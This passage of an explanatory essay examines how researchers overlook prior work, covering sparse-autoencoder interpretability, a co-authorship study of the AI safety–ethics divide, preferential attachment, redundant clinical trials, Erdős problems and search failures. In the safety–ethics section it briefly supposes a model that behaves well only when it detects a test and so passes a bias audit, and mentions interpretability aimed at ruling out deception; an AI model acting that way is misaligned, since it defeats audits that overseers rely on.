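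Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), a second group working on the same method, tested cause and effect more directly in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They gave a model a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to somebody, whom the model should identify as Bob. They ran the sentence again with Vanessa in place of Bob, then copied dictionary amounts from the second run into the first to make the first run's predictions match the second's. This took fewer changes than principal component analysis did, an older way of splitting data into directions. But the dictionary lost information. When they replaced one layer of a small model with the dictionary's reconstruction of it, perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

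The charge of rediscovery does not fit these two papers well, because both cite Yun and colleagues, and Cunningham and colleagues also call sparse dictionary learning a "well-known" problem and cite Olshausen and Field. The developers knew the method was not new, though a newcomer who relied on guides that begin in 2021 could easily have believed it was.

Bricken and colleagues also argue that their question differs from that of earlier research on "disentanglement", which tries to make each dimension of a model's internal space stand for one thing. That approach yields at most as many features as there are dimensions. If superposition is real, the model has more features than that, and forcing it to use one per dimension would make it discard some. This is a good reply to the claim that superposition is just disentanglement under another name, but it distinguishes the new work less well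 from that of Yun and colleagues. Bricken and colleagues describe Yun and colleagues' BERT dictionary as having fewer entries than dimensions, whereas Yun and colleagues write that it typically has more.

The purposes differed too. Yun and colleagues wanted to visualise what BERT had learned. The safety researchers wanted parts that they could trace, monitor and change, and Cunningham and colleagues mention the distant hope of listing all of a model's features to guarantee that it will not deceive anyone. The safety researchers therefore tested how each entry affects the output. But NLP researchers had already checked neurons and probes by intervening on them, so the safety researchers mostly combined existing ideas and applied them on a much larger scale.

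Anthropic's researchers spent a long time trying to build models without superposition before they concluded that this would not make neurons interpretable. They could not have learned this from the older papers on word vectors and BERT, since nobody had tried it on language models in the same way. Closer attention to that work might still have saved some time.

By 2025 the two groups had moved closer together. NLP researchers increasingly call their work mechanistic, partly because students and funders look for the word. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, independent safety organisations, Harvard and MIT. It appeared only about four years after Anthropic's early work on language models. The groups came together much faster than control theorists and the early AI safety community had, presumably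 because they were studying the same models and competing for the same conference places.

### Measuring the gap between safety and ethics

The divide between AI safety and AI ethics is wider, and Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure it in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language, ethics and security, covering 2020 to 2025. They kept the papers that matched at least one of their 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model remove those that were not mainly about either subject, which left 6,442 papers.

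Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by the total number of safety and ethics keywords it matched. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword would score 0.75. They labelled the 2,874 papers that scored 1 as pure safety, the 2,959 that scored 0 as pure ethics, and the 609 in between as mixed.

The labels are based on vocabulary, which is a rough guide to a researcher's community. "Interpretability" and "explainability" are both safety keywords, so an NLP researcher who has never thought about existential risk can count as a safety researcher. Both sides of the interpretability dispute would get the same label, so the study could not detect the divide between them.

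Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. Their main result is that 83.1% of the links join two people on the same side, a measure known as homophily. They call this the "starkest evidence" of a schism.

To judge that figure, one needs to know what it would be if people chose their co-authors without regard to side. Roytburg and Miller report that it is higher than chance but not what chance would give. Their other figures make it possible to work this out. Of the links that involve a safety author, 73.5% are between two safety authors, and for ethics the figure is 68.2%. Together these imply that of every 100 links, about 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 join one of each. Safety authors therefore account for 55.3% of the link ends and ethics authors for 44.7%. If the ends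 were paired at random, the share of links within a side would be

0.553² + 0.447² ≈ 0.51

The 83% should therefore be compared with about 51%, not with zero. Links across the divide are about a third as common as they would be by chance.

Even 51% is probably too low, because a joint paper helps determine its authors' labels. Suppose two researchers have each written three papers, including one they wrote together, and a coin toss decides whether each paper is labeled safety or ethics. Each researcher gets the label that most of their papers have. The two researchers will get the same label 62.5% of the time, because the joint paper counts toward both of their labels. Roytburg and Miller's random baseline shuffles the authors' labels directly, which removes this effect.

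Their network of papers, which links papers that share an author, avoids the problem because they label each paper from its own words. Homophily in this network is 71.2%, compared with about 52% expected by chance under the same calculation, so the separation is still real but smaller. Any two research topics would show some separation, since people tend to keep working on the same thing, and Roytburg and Miller do not compare safety and ethics with another pair of fields.

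By their own count, 51% of authors with at least two papers had matched keywords from both lists, which is also some evidence against the idea of two closed camps.

Roytburg and Miller also found that a small number of people connect the two fields, but this reveals very little about safety and ethics in particular, because prolific authors connect almost everyone in a co-authorship network, whichever groups one picks. The 5% of authors with the most collaborators lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was 86.4%. The abstract attributes more than 85% of the connections to 5% of papers, but the underlying figures are for authors.

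Roytburg and Miller also measured how many pairs of authors are connected by a given number of steps from one co-author to the next.

| Steps allowed | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

If the labels were random, 21.5% of mixed pairs would be connected within five steps. The actual figure is 16.9%, which is again evidence of some separation. But at both five and seven steps, an ethics researcher is more likely to be connected to a given safety researcher than to another ethics researcher, so the ethics authors are better described as scattered than as a closed community.

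Co-authorship data show who works together but not who has read whose work. Wallach and Allen had read the Singularity Institute's arguments and answered them in print, yet a network like this one would show no link between them and the Institute. It cannot distinguish researchers who never found a body of work from those who found it and discounted it. Citations would be better evidence of awareness, because a researcher who cites a paper has at least heard of it. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because citations are a noisy signal, and they acknowledge that they measured social and institutional separation, which does not rule out an exchange of ideas. Their collection also omits preprints, company reports and forum posts, where much safety research appears.

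### How broadly to define AI safety

Whether the two fields are separate depends partly on what counts as AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* that defining AI safety by existential risk excludes researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and turns people who doubt forecasts of that risk against safety measures in general.

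The review searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed papers for terms related to AI combined with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search ended on 1 November 2023. The review also followed references to and from 11 influential papers. Together, these searches produced 2,783 candidates, of which the review kept 383. It excluded papers that did not give the need for safe AI as a motive, so the remaining papers are by people who meant to work on safety. This makes the review stronger evidence than a count of accidental contributions. An engineer who wants a robot to explore without breaking anything may have no interest in superintelligence and still consider her work AI safety.

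Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the risks these papers address into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, where a system performs badly because its data contain errors or unusual cases. The least common was "undesirable behaviour". Their examples of that type are a paper on whether an agent will accept correction and another on what happens when an agent can modify its own code. These were the early AI safety community's own questions. The review therefore contradicts the claim that nobody else works on AI safety, but it gives some support to the claim that few people work on the part that most worried that community. The support is limited because the review leaves out the forums where much of that work appears.

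The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2025 for an even broader definition, under which AI safety is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Bias and privacy would then belong to the field as much as loss of control does. One advantage is that people must defend their priorities by comparing harms and cannot rule a harm out of the subject. But like the headcounts of the 2010s, this definition depends on the purpose of the work, so it would still exclude an engineer who makes a speech recogniser more reliable only to increase sales.

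A broad definition of the field also makes it easier to overlook a gap when the total is large, as a commenter on Leech's model had warned, while a narrow one leaves out relevant work. Naming the specific problem avoids both mistakes, whatever the field is called.

### Whether the two fields have the same problem

The distance between safety and ethics partly reflects a disagreement about what goes wrong. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers tend to blame a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers blame the institutions that build and use the system. Suppose a company that has always preferred to hire men installs a program to rank applicants, and the program learns that preference perfectly. The program would pass a test of whether it does what its user wants. An ethics researcher would ask why the company's wishes should decide the matter, and whether the applicants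 can challenge the result. Conversely, a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could easily pass an audit for bias.

Each side also objects to the other's priorities. Critics of AI safety say attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from work on harms that people, often in marginalised groups, already suffer. Critics of AI ethics say demands for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to act on. Neither objection depends on being unaware of the other side's work, so this part of the separation is a case of *found but discounted*.

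But the complaints apply to only some parts of the other field. Safety researchers who want an AI to follow human values need a fair way to decide whose values, and ethics researchers have experience involving the people a system affects in its design. Ethics researchers who want to know why a model treats two applicants differently could use interpretability methods, including the dictionaries that both NLP and safety researchers have worked on. Roytburg and Miller propose joint conference sessions with reviewers from both fields, and tests that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats different groups fairly. A developer could not pass such a test by making the model refuse more requests from one group than from another.

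## The same mistake in network science, medicine and mathematics

Researchers in network science, medicine and mathematics have also repeated or announced work that somebody had already done, much as newcomers to adversarial machine learning overlooked its first decade. These cases are useful comparisons because a reader can often check whether the earlier work answered the same question.

### Physicists and social networks

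The psychiatrist Jacob Moreno coined the word "sociometry" in 1934 for mapping the ties between people. According to Borgatti et al. (2009), he imagined it as a kind of physics with "social atoms" and laws of "social gravitation". In the 1940s and 1950s others began to describe social networks with matrix algebra and graph theory, and by the 1990s the subject had its own journal, software and textbooks.

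Physicists began studying networks in large numbers after 1998, when Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz published a model of "small worlds", networks in which most links are local but anyone can reach anyone else in a few steps. In a 2004 history of social network analysis, the sociologist Linton Freeman graphed citations and found that physicists and social network researchers mostly cited members of their own group. A social scientist who reproduced the graph in Crooked Timber's *Isolated social networkers* welcomed the extra effort but complained that much of the physicists' work had "completely ignored decades worth of work by social scientists".

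We can't tell from the graph whether the physicists had never heard of the older work or had decided they didn't need it, but the history of one formula is more informative.

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, wanted to explain why a few papers collect hundreds of citations while most collect hardly any. In 1976 he proposed that new papers tend to cite papers that others have already cited. If a paper has *q* citations so far, its chance of getting the next one is proportional to

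q + 1

Without the 1, a paper with no citations could never get its first. Price called the process cumulative advantage. In 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert published a general rule for how networks grow, which they called preferential attachment. Each new node arrives with *m* links, and the chance that a link goes to a particular existing node is proportional to *k*, the number of links that node already has.

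The two rules look less alike than they are, because *k* includes the links a node brought with it. A node that arrived with *m* links and has since received *q* more has k = q + m. So both rules have the form

chance of the next link ∝ q + a

where *a* is 1 for Price and *m* for Barabási and Albert. In a large network, the share of nodes that have received *q* links then falls off roughly as

q^−(2 + a/m)

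The exponent is always 3 in Barabási and Albert's 1999 model. In Price's model, it is 2.1 if the average paper has ten references. Doubling *q* therefore divides the number of nodes by 8 in Barabási and Albert's model and by about 4.3 in Price's. The slopes differ, but both models have the same mechanism and produce the same type of curve.

Barabási and Albert knew that social network analysis existed, since they cited a standard textbook on it, but they missed the result they needed, which was in the literature on citations. They listed scientific citations among the networks they wanted to explain, yet did not cite Price, who had explained them 23 years earlier. Price had predecessors too. Udny Yule used a similar mechanism in 1925 to explain why a few genera contain so many species, and Herbert Simon applied one to word frequencies in 1955. The founding story of social network analysis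 is also doubtful. Kadushin, in a review of Freeman's history, credits many features of Moreno's sociometry to his collaborators.

The two communities made contact fairly quickly. Watts joined a sociology department in 2000, and in 2003 the physicist Mark Newman described Price's model in a widely read review that treated the 1999 rule as a rediscovery. Physicists also borrowed the sociologists' tools, especially measures of centrality, which score the importance of a node's position. One measure, which Freeman defined in 1977, counts how many of the shortest paths between other nodes pass through a given node. Freeman reports in *Going the Wrong Way on a One-Way Street* that physicists and biologists now use centrality widely. He notes that ideas usually move in the opposite direction, from the natural sciences to the social sciences. If physicists expected this, they had little reason to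 search the sociology journals.

The rediscovery probably did little harm except to Price, who had died in 1983 and did not get the credit. The physicists had data about the web that he never had, and they brought the idea to a far larger audience. As Merton argued, repeating a discovery gives it more chances to be noticed.

### Trials that did not mention earlier trials

In medicine, this mistake can harm patients. If earlier trials have shown that a treatment works, a doctor who tests it again against a placebo withholds it from about half the participants.

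In *A Systematic Examination of the Citation of Prior Research in Reports of Randomized, Controlled Trials* (2011), Karen Robinson and Steven Goodman measured how often reports of new trials cite earlier trials on the same question. They took their lists of related trials from 227 meta-analyses, in which researchers had already searched for trials on the same question and pooled the results. For each of 1,523 trials, they listed the trials in the same meta-analysis that had appeared more than a year earlier, then counted how many of these the report cited.

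The median report cited 21% of the earlier trials. The median number cited was two, regardless of how many existed. Of the 1,101 reports of trials with at least five predecessors, 23% cited none of them and another 23% cited only one.

Authors may know of a trial and still not cite it, since journals limit the length of reference lists and one review can be cited instead of ten trials. But authors who knew the literature and picked the best of it would presumably cite more when there was more to cite. A report that cites no earlier trial also looks like the first on its question, even if its authors don't say so.

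*Redundant trials can be prevented* lists several attempts to measure the waste. In the best-known, Lau and colleagues (1992) pooled 33 trials of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack, adding them one at a time by date and recalculating the result after each. By 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients, the reduction in deaths was statistically significant. The next 25 trials enrolled 34,542 patients and made little or no difference to the estimate.

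If half of those later patients went without the drug, and it saves two or three lives per hundred, about what the largest trials found, then roughly 350 to 520 people died in the comparison groups who would have lived with treatment. Few of them would have received streptokinase outside a trial, though, because most doctors were not yet using it. The greater loss was among heart attack patients everywhere who went untreated while the evidence was scattered across separate papers.

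Streptokinase is also a weaker example of ignorance than it looks. Two very large trials, published in 1986 and 1988, account for nearly 29,000 of the later patients. Some of the people who ran the 1988 trial knew about the earlier results, because they had pooled them in 1985. The earlier trials were mostly small and of uneven quality, and doctors had not found them convincing. Recalculating after every trial also makes a chance significant result more likely, which is another reason for caution. In the largest trials, then, the earlier evidence was *found but discounted*, for respectable reasons.

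The trials of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding in heart surgery, are a clearer case. Fergusson and colleagues (2005) calculated that 12 trials had established by mid-1992 that aprotinin reduced the need for transfusions. Researchers published another 52 trials by 2002. The median report cited 20% of the earlier trials, and only 7 of 44 later reports cited the largest one, which had 1,784 patients.

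Researchers can now avoid this more easily by consulting a systematic review, which tries to collect all the evidence on a question, but they used to do so rarely. *Systematic reviews are rarely used to contextualise new results* includes two surveys of trial reports in five leading medical journals. In May 1997, 6 of 26 reports cited a systematic review, and in May 2001, 3 of 33 did. No report in either month updated a review with its own results.

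Citation has improved since then. *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021* covers 4,003 trials and found that the share citing at least one earlier systematic review rose from 35.5% in 2007 and 2008 to 71.8% from 2020 onwards. Larger trials were more likely than small ones to cite a review, and industry-funded trials were less likely than others. But a citation doesn't show that the review influenced the trial's design. People who write reviews also miss other reviews. One survey in *Justification of research using systematic reviews continues to be inconsistent* found that meta-analyses in leading journals cited only about two thirds of the earlier reviews on their subjects.

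### "Open" problems with published solutions

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, scattered his unsolved problems over more than a thousand papers. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them in early 2023 because he found it hard to remember which ones were solved, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). He put the list on a website and marked each problem as solved or open. Bloom explained in a disclaimer that "open" reflected "the current belief of the owner of this website", and that there might be literature he didn't know about.

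In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing the list and thought that Problem 339 looked too easy to be open. He told Scientific American (*Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*) that he would once have tried one Google search after another. This time he asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, who was on leave from a university to work at OpenAI, then used GPT-5 to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

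Sellke correctly announced that the ten problems had been "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then posted that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved Erdős problems" that had "all been open for decades", quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers that he personally hadn't known about. Weil deleted the post, and the researchers admitted the mistake, according to The Decoder. The disclaimer was public, but most mathematicians take "open" to mean something much stronger.

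In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), Sawhney and Sellke explain why the solutions had been hard to find. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper full of other problems, which about 700 later papers cite, so following the citations by hand would have taken a very long time. The solution to Problem 1043 is a brief comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and it relies on an earlier paper in German. Even the reviewer who summarised the 1961 paper for mathematicians missed the solution. A 1984 paper solves Problem 515 as a special case of a theorem about another class of functions, without mentioning Erdős or his problem.

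One of the partial solutions needed an extra step of reasoning. Problem 750 is whether a certain kind of infinite network can exist in which every group of *m* points contains nearly *m*/2 points with no links between them. A 1982 paper that Erdős co-wrote proves a result that sounds different. It constructs a network in which nearly all of any *m* points can be divided into two sides, with no links inside either side. But if 90 of 100 points are divided this way, the larger side has at least 45, with no links between them. GPT-5 found the paper and supplied this step, neither of which a keyword search could have done reliably.

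AI can also hide earlier work. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. It produced an elegant proof of half the answer, and they found the other half themselves. They soon learned that Noga Alon of Princeton had posted the whole answer online nearly three years before, and that GPT-5's proof was the same as his. When someone later asked GPT-5 whether it knew anything about the question, it named Alon's paper.

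On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a student who worked on Erdős problems with his friend Liam Price, posted an AI-generated proof for Problem 333. Barreto wrote that "to the best of our knowledge" it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved autonomously before any human had solved it. Yudkowsky had hedged similarly in 2006. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in a 1977 paper. This was the second time this had happened to Barreto, and he asked everyone on the site to search the literature harder.

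By 4 January he and Price had a solution to Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, called it a milestone, but added that there were similar results with similar proofs and that most of AI's previous solutions had later turned up in the literature. Problem 397 was from a 2012 selection test for China's mathematics team, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

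That month, a team led by Google DeepMind ran a larger test. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) covered 700 problems marked open on the list. AI proposed and checked solutions, and human experts judged the ones that survived. The work addressed 13 problems. In the version of 5 February, five of the solutions seemed new and eight were already in the literature. The team had just stopped counting one solution as new, and Quanta Magazine later gave the totals as four and nine.

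Feng and colleagues concluded that these problems had been open "through obscurity rather than difficulty". About two thirds of the problems their AI could deal with had published solutions. That proportion may not hold for the whole list, because the problems AI could solve in January were mostly among the easiest, and easy problems are more likely to have old solutions. A newcomer who finds a question that looks both easy and untouched therefore has reason to search again.

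Tao's public record of AI work on the list supports the same conclusion. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts its entries up to 30 June 2026. AI had solved or made progress on 57 problems with little human help, and nobody had found comparable earlier work. For another 24, somebody later found such work. If the categories don't overlap, people have found comparable earlier work for 30% of the cases that first looked new, and that share can only rise as they find more old papers. AI had also helped to search the literature on 77 problems.

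By then AI was solving problems that nobody had solved before. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture on unit distances, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a benchmark he helped create, Bloom writes that many of the problems AI solved were obscure, and that mathematicians had forgotten them until his website made them popular. But he names the unit distance conjecture and two others as famous problems with long histories of partial results. The label "open" was reliable for these problems because many people had kept looking for solutions.

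The list itself has changed less than the headlines might suggest. The figures below come from Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*.

| | September 2025 | 17 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | 992 | 1,221 |
| Resolved | 352 (35.5%) | 576 (47.2%) |
| Open or unresolved | 640 | 645 |

The list grew by 229 problems and the number of resolved ones by 224, so the number of unresolved problems rose by five. In 2026 the site's maintainers changed 119 entries to resolved, 28 of them in January and 14 in September. These figures include both new proofs and old ones that somebody has found. Users, including Bloom and Tao, also began to post when they had searched for an existing solution and found nothing. Later visitors can therefore see whether anyone has looked, which the word "open" had never shown.

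### How AI safety compares

In several of these cases, as in AI safety, the two literatures used different vocabulary. Someone searching for "preferential attachment" in 1999 would not have found "cumulative advantage", and someone searching for "utility function" in 2013 could have missed the engineers' "performance index". Corrections also tended to come from people who already knew the other literature and only had to point to it. Bloom corrected Weil, and Steinhardt told Yudkowsky about inverse reinforcement learning.

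Isolation from universities may well have made the early AI safety community's mistakes worse, but it can't fully explain them, because people inside academia made the same kind of mistake. Barabási and Albert were university physicists publishing in *Science*, and the doctors who left out earlier trials had reviewers and editors to read their reports. Academics have access to the older work, but they still have to suspect that it exists before they will look for it.

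The fields differ most in how easily anyone can tell that two pieces of work address the same problem. A mathematician who reads the 1961 paper can establish that it settles Problem 1043. After Yudkowsky had heard about programs that infer a driver's goals, he and Steinhardt still disagreed about how much the programs mattered, and neither could have settled that by citing existing work. Medicine is somewhere in between, because experts who had read the same streptokinase trials could still disagree about whether the question was settled.

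A published solution to an Erdős problem also leaves nothing to do except perhaps find a better proof. No paper in control theory or formal verification would have finished the work on Friendly AI. Gordon had verified agents that changed their plans, but not agents that could change their own checker. Anyone who read her work in 2005 would still have had a research problem, but it would have been better defined.

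The claims also differ in form. Barreto claimed that one result was new, and one paper from 1977 was enough to refute him. The early AI safety community mostly claimed that very few people were working on a subject, and a single counterexample barely affects a claim like that. Someone who learned of Ng and Russell's work could add two names to the count and still believe that the field was almost empty.

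## Search methods that make a problem look empty

People who say nobody else is working on their problem have usually looked for others, at least briefly. They may have searched for a phrase online, followed some references, asked friends or gone through a list of organisations. Each method tends to miss certain kinds of work, and searchers are bad at judging how much they have missed.

### Lawyers who expected to find 75%

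The clearest evidence of this misjudgement comes from *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985), which tested searches of almost 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, that two lawyers were using to defend a large company in a lawsuit. The lawyers said they needed at least 75% of the documents relevant to each question. Two paralegals who knew the case and the software searched for combinations of words and sent the lawyers the results. The lawyers rated every document and could ask for as many further searches as they liked. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results were good enough.

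Blair and Maron then calculated precision, which is the share of the retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall, which is the share of the relevant documents that the search retrieved. Recall is much harder to measure because somebody has to find out what the search missed. To estimate it, Blair and Maron drew random samples from parts of the collection that seemed likely to contain missed documents. They gave the samples to the lawyers, who did not know that the documents came from sampling rather than an ordinary search.

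Across 40 questions, average precision was 79% and average recall was 20%. Recall for individual searches ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. The 20% average is a maximum, since there may have been more relevant documents in the parts that Blair and Maron did not sample.

The lawyers were astonished. They knew the case well and had a strong reason to be thorough, but they had seen only what the searches retrieved, and about four fifths of that was useful. Someone who searched for "Friendly AI" in 2010 would similarly have found mostly relevant results, with no sign that control engineers had written about inferring goals.

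We can't infer the recall of other searches from one lawsuit and one piece of 1980s software. Earlier tests had gone well, but they used collections of fewer than 760 documents, where a searcher can type one broad word and read every result. In the lawyers' collection, many single words retrieved more than 10,000 documents. The paralegals had to add words to shorten the list, and each added word excluded relevant documents. People from a small field may have learned to trust a way of searching that fails in a large one.

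### Searching in one's own words

A keyword search finds only texts that contain the searcher's words, so it misses work by people who use different words for the same thing, a problem called vocabulary mismatch. Furnas and colleagues (1987), in *The vocabulary problem in human-system communication*, studied which words people spontaneously choose for things in five areas where they might use a computer. In every area, two people favoured the same word less than 20% of the time. Furnas and colleagues add that lists of alternative names can make people three to five times as successful at finding what they want (quoted in a blog post by Durusau).

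Researchers in one field probably agree on terms more often than that, because they learn them from the same textbooks, an advantage that researchers in different fields don't have. *What's in a name?* describes, for example, how biochemists rediscovered the idea of "fluctuation fit" under the name "conformational selection".

In the lawsuit, the lawyers wanted everything about a certain accident, so the paralegals searched for "accident" along with the relevant names. Blair and Maron later found documents that called it an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty". People who wanted to blame somebody tended to write "accident", while those who might be at fault preferred "unfortunate situation". The minutes of one meeting began with a remark that everyone knew why they were there.

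Blair and Maron spent more than 40 hours searching the collection for different names for one device. They began with "trap correction", but other documents used "wire warp" or "shunt correction system". The inventor's papers used "Roman circle method", and the people who tested the device in another city wrote about the "air truck". Blair and Maron stopped because they ran out of time, and saw no reason to think they had found every name.

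Some relevant documents did not use a general term. A search for "steel quantity" missed reports that counted girders and beams. Much of the early work on robustness was similarly specific. A paper on how spammers get past a filter may not mention AI safety, in which case a search for that phrase would miss it.

Making a search more precise can make this problem much worse. A search succeeds with a given word only if the searcher thinks of it and the author used it. Blair and Maron gave an example in which the searcher thinks of one word with probability 0.6 and a relevant document contains it with probability 0.7, which gives a 42% chance of success. For a second word, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, which gives 30%. If the search requires both words, the chance is

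0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13

With five required words and a probability of 0.7 at every step, the chance that a search finds a relevant document falls below 3%. These figures are too pessimistic because they assume that the words occur independently, whereas a document that contains "reward" is more likely than most to contain "policy". But they show why a detailed description of a problem makes a poor search query.

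Searchers can compensate by adding alternative terms instead of required ones. In discussing the lawsuit study, Salton (1986) suggested broadening queries with synonyms and related terms. The software already let users supply lists of synonyms, but a searcher has to know the synonyms to list them. Blair and Maron compared the user to someone who buys a combination lock and has to work out the combination. Someone at MIRI who had thought of "performance index" as a synonym for "utility function" would already have known something about control theory.

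### Following citations

Citation chaining avoids some of the problems of keyword search. The searcher starts from a known paper, follows its references back to older work, and uses a citation index to find newer papers that cite it.

*Effectiveness and efficiency of search methods in systematic reviews of complex evidence* (Greenhalgh and Peacock, 2005) traced where each of the 495 sources in a review had come from. The review covered 13 research traditions and examined how new ways of organising services spread through healthcare. Only 30% of the sources came from the planned search of databases and journals, while 51% came from citation chaining and 24% from what the team already knew or learned from contacts. The shares add up to slightly more than 100%, presumably because some sources were found by more than one route.

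| Method | Time spent | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Searching 15 databases | About two weeks | One useful paper every 40 minutes |
| Going through 32 journals by hand | A month | One useful paper every nine hours |
| Finding later papers that cite a key paper | About a day | One useful paper every 15 minutes |
| Own knowledge and emails to colleagues | Little | 23% of all sources |

Greenhalgh and Peacock could not separate the time they spent following references backwards from the time they spent reading the papers. Looking for later papers that cited the key ones was quick and uncovered three systematic reviews that no other method found.

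A question that crosses fields is harder to search for than a medical treatment because there is no one obvious place to look. Most good trials of a treatment are in four standard databases, and in an earlier study that Greenhalgh and Peacock cite, searching 26 more added only 2.4%. In *Systematic reviews of health effects of social interventions*, Ogilvie, Hamilton and colleagues (2005) looked for evidence on persuading people to walk or cycle instead of driving, and found only four of the 69 relevant studies in the usual health databases.

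Citation chaining worked well for Greenhalgh's team partly because six researchers had deliberately started in many traditions. A search that starts from one paper reaches only papers connected to it by a chain of references. Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that he knew of no major technical works to cite on global catastrophe caused by AI, so a reader who started from his chapter would have had few references on that subject to follow.

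The information scientist Don Swanson looked for connections that citation chaining cannot find. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, call two sets of papers "noninteractive" if neither cites the other and no third paper cites them together. Such sets can still be closely related. If one set shows that A affects B and the other shows that B affects C, a reader of both can infer that A might affect C, even though nobody has published the connection.

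Swanson's first example was Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up. Some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others that Raynaud's patients often have unusually viscous blood. In 1986 Swanson suggested that fish oil might help them. Two years later, researchers in Albany reported a trial with 32 patients and concluded that fish oil might improve their tolerance of cold, though one trial of that size gives the suggestion only modest support. Swanson also connected magnesium deficiency with migraine through eleven separate links, and more than a dozen research groups later reported supporting evidence.

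Swanson and Smalheiser wrote a program to help find such pairs. It compares the titles of papers in two fields and lists the words the two sets share, leaving out about 5,000 common ones. A person then has to judge which of these words suggest a real connection. The program depends on some shared vocabulary, so it would work less well if one field wrote only about performance indexes and the other only about reward functions.

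Control theory and early AI safety fit part of this pattern. Control theory had methods for inferring an operator's goals, and AI safety had an argument that a future machine would need to infer people's goals. Some machine learning papers probably connected the two fields, so calling them noninteractive would go too far. Swanson and Smalheiser also point out that a missing citation does not prove that nobody had thought of a connection, because people do not publish everything they know.

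Citation chaining can also fail when researchers repeatedly make the same discovery without knowing about earlier work. *Pity the Scientist Who Discovers the Discovered* (Kolata, 2006) describes a paper which showed how an investor who picks shares at random and keeps them could beat a group of professionals. The researchers learned that others had made the same discovery at least 16 times since the 1950s. Vohra, one of the researchers, said that none of their predecessors had realised the work wasn't original. If so, the citations in those earlier papers would not have led a reader to any previous version.

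### Asking colleagues

Asking colleagues can turn up work that a keyword search misses, because a colleague can understand a problem described in unfamiliar words. Greenhalgh and Peacock got nearly a quarter of their sources by asking colleagues or from their own knowledge. They also found five papers by chance, including a major systematic review that somebody who didn't know about the project handed to a team member in a coffee queue.

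Asking colleagues is a weak search method because they tend to read the same things. If ten people all learned about a subject from the same forum, asking all ten reveals little more than asking one. Persi Diaconis's search failed because everyone he asked belonged to a community that had little contact with Soviet mathematics.

Even a well-informed outsider may not think of the relevant work at once. In the 2013 conversation, Steinhardt already knew of the researchers who inferred a driver's goals, but he did not immediately think of them when Yudkowsky asked, "Who's working on it?"

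Blair and Maron noticed that the lawyers in their study could not list the relevant documents from memory but recognised them very consistently. So it probably helps to show an expert something concrete. "Have you seen a program that works out what a driver wants by watching her?" is easier to answer than "Who works on value learning?" because the expert does not have to translate the question before searching their memory.

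Muehlhauser used this method better in MIRI's later interviews with verification researchers, because he asked people outside the community about their own work. What he learned still depended on whom he chose to interview.

### Counting organisations, motives and English papers

People may estimate the size of a field by listing its organisations and funders. Such a list is easy to compile and check, and it works well if most people in the field have jobs named after the problem, but it misses those who work in departments, companies and government laboratories with other names. The US Naval Research Laboratory employed Gordon when she verified agents that learn, and NASA paid for Obermayer and Muckler's study of what human operators want. Nobody compiling a list of AI safety organisations would have thought of either institution. More recently, McAleese's list of organisations left out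 the three institutions that, by ETO's count, publish the most safety research.

A list also tends to confirm what its compiler already believes. People add an organisation because it calls its work AI safety, then conclude from the list that only organisations using that label do AI safety. The Future of Life Institute avoided this in 2015 by inviting anyone to apply for a grant, and it heard from teams that nobody had listed.

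Counting only people with the right motive, as in Farquhar's 2017 total, is a different kind of mistake, because someone can find all the parallel work and still leave it out. It is reasonable to ask how many people share the community's concern, but that count misleads readers who take it to include everyone whose work would help.

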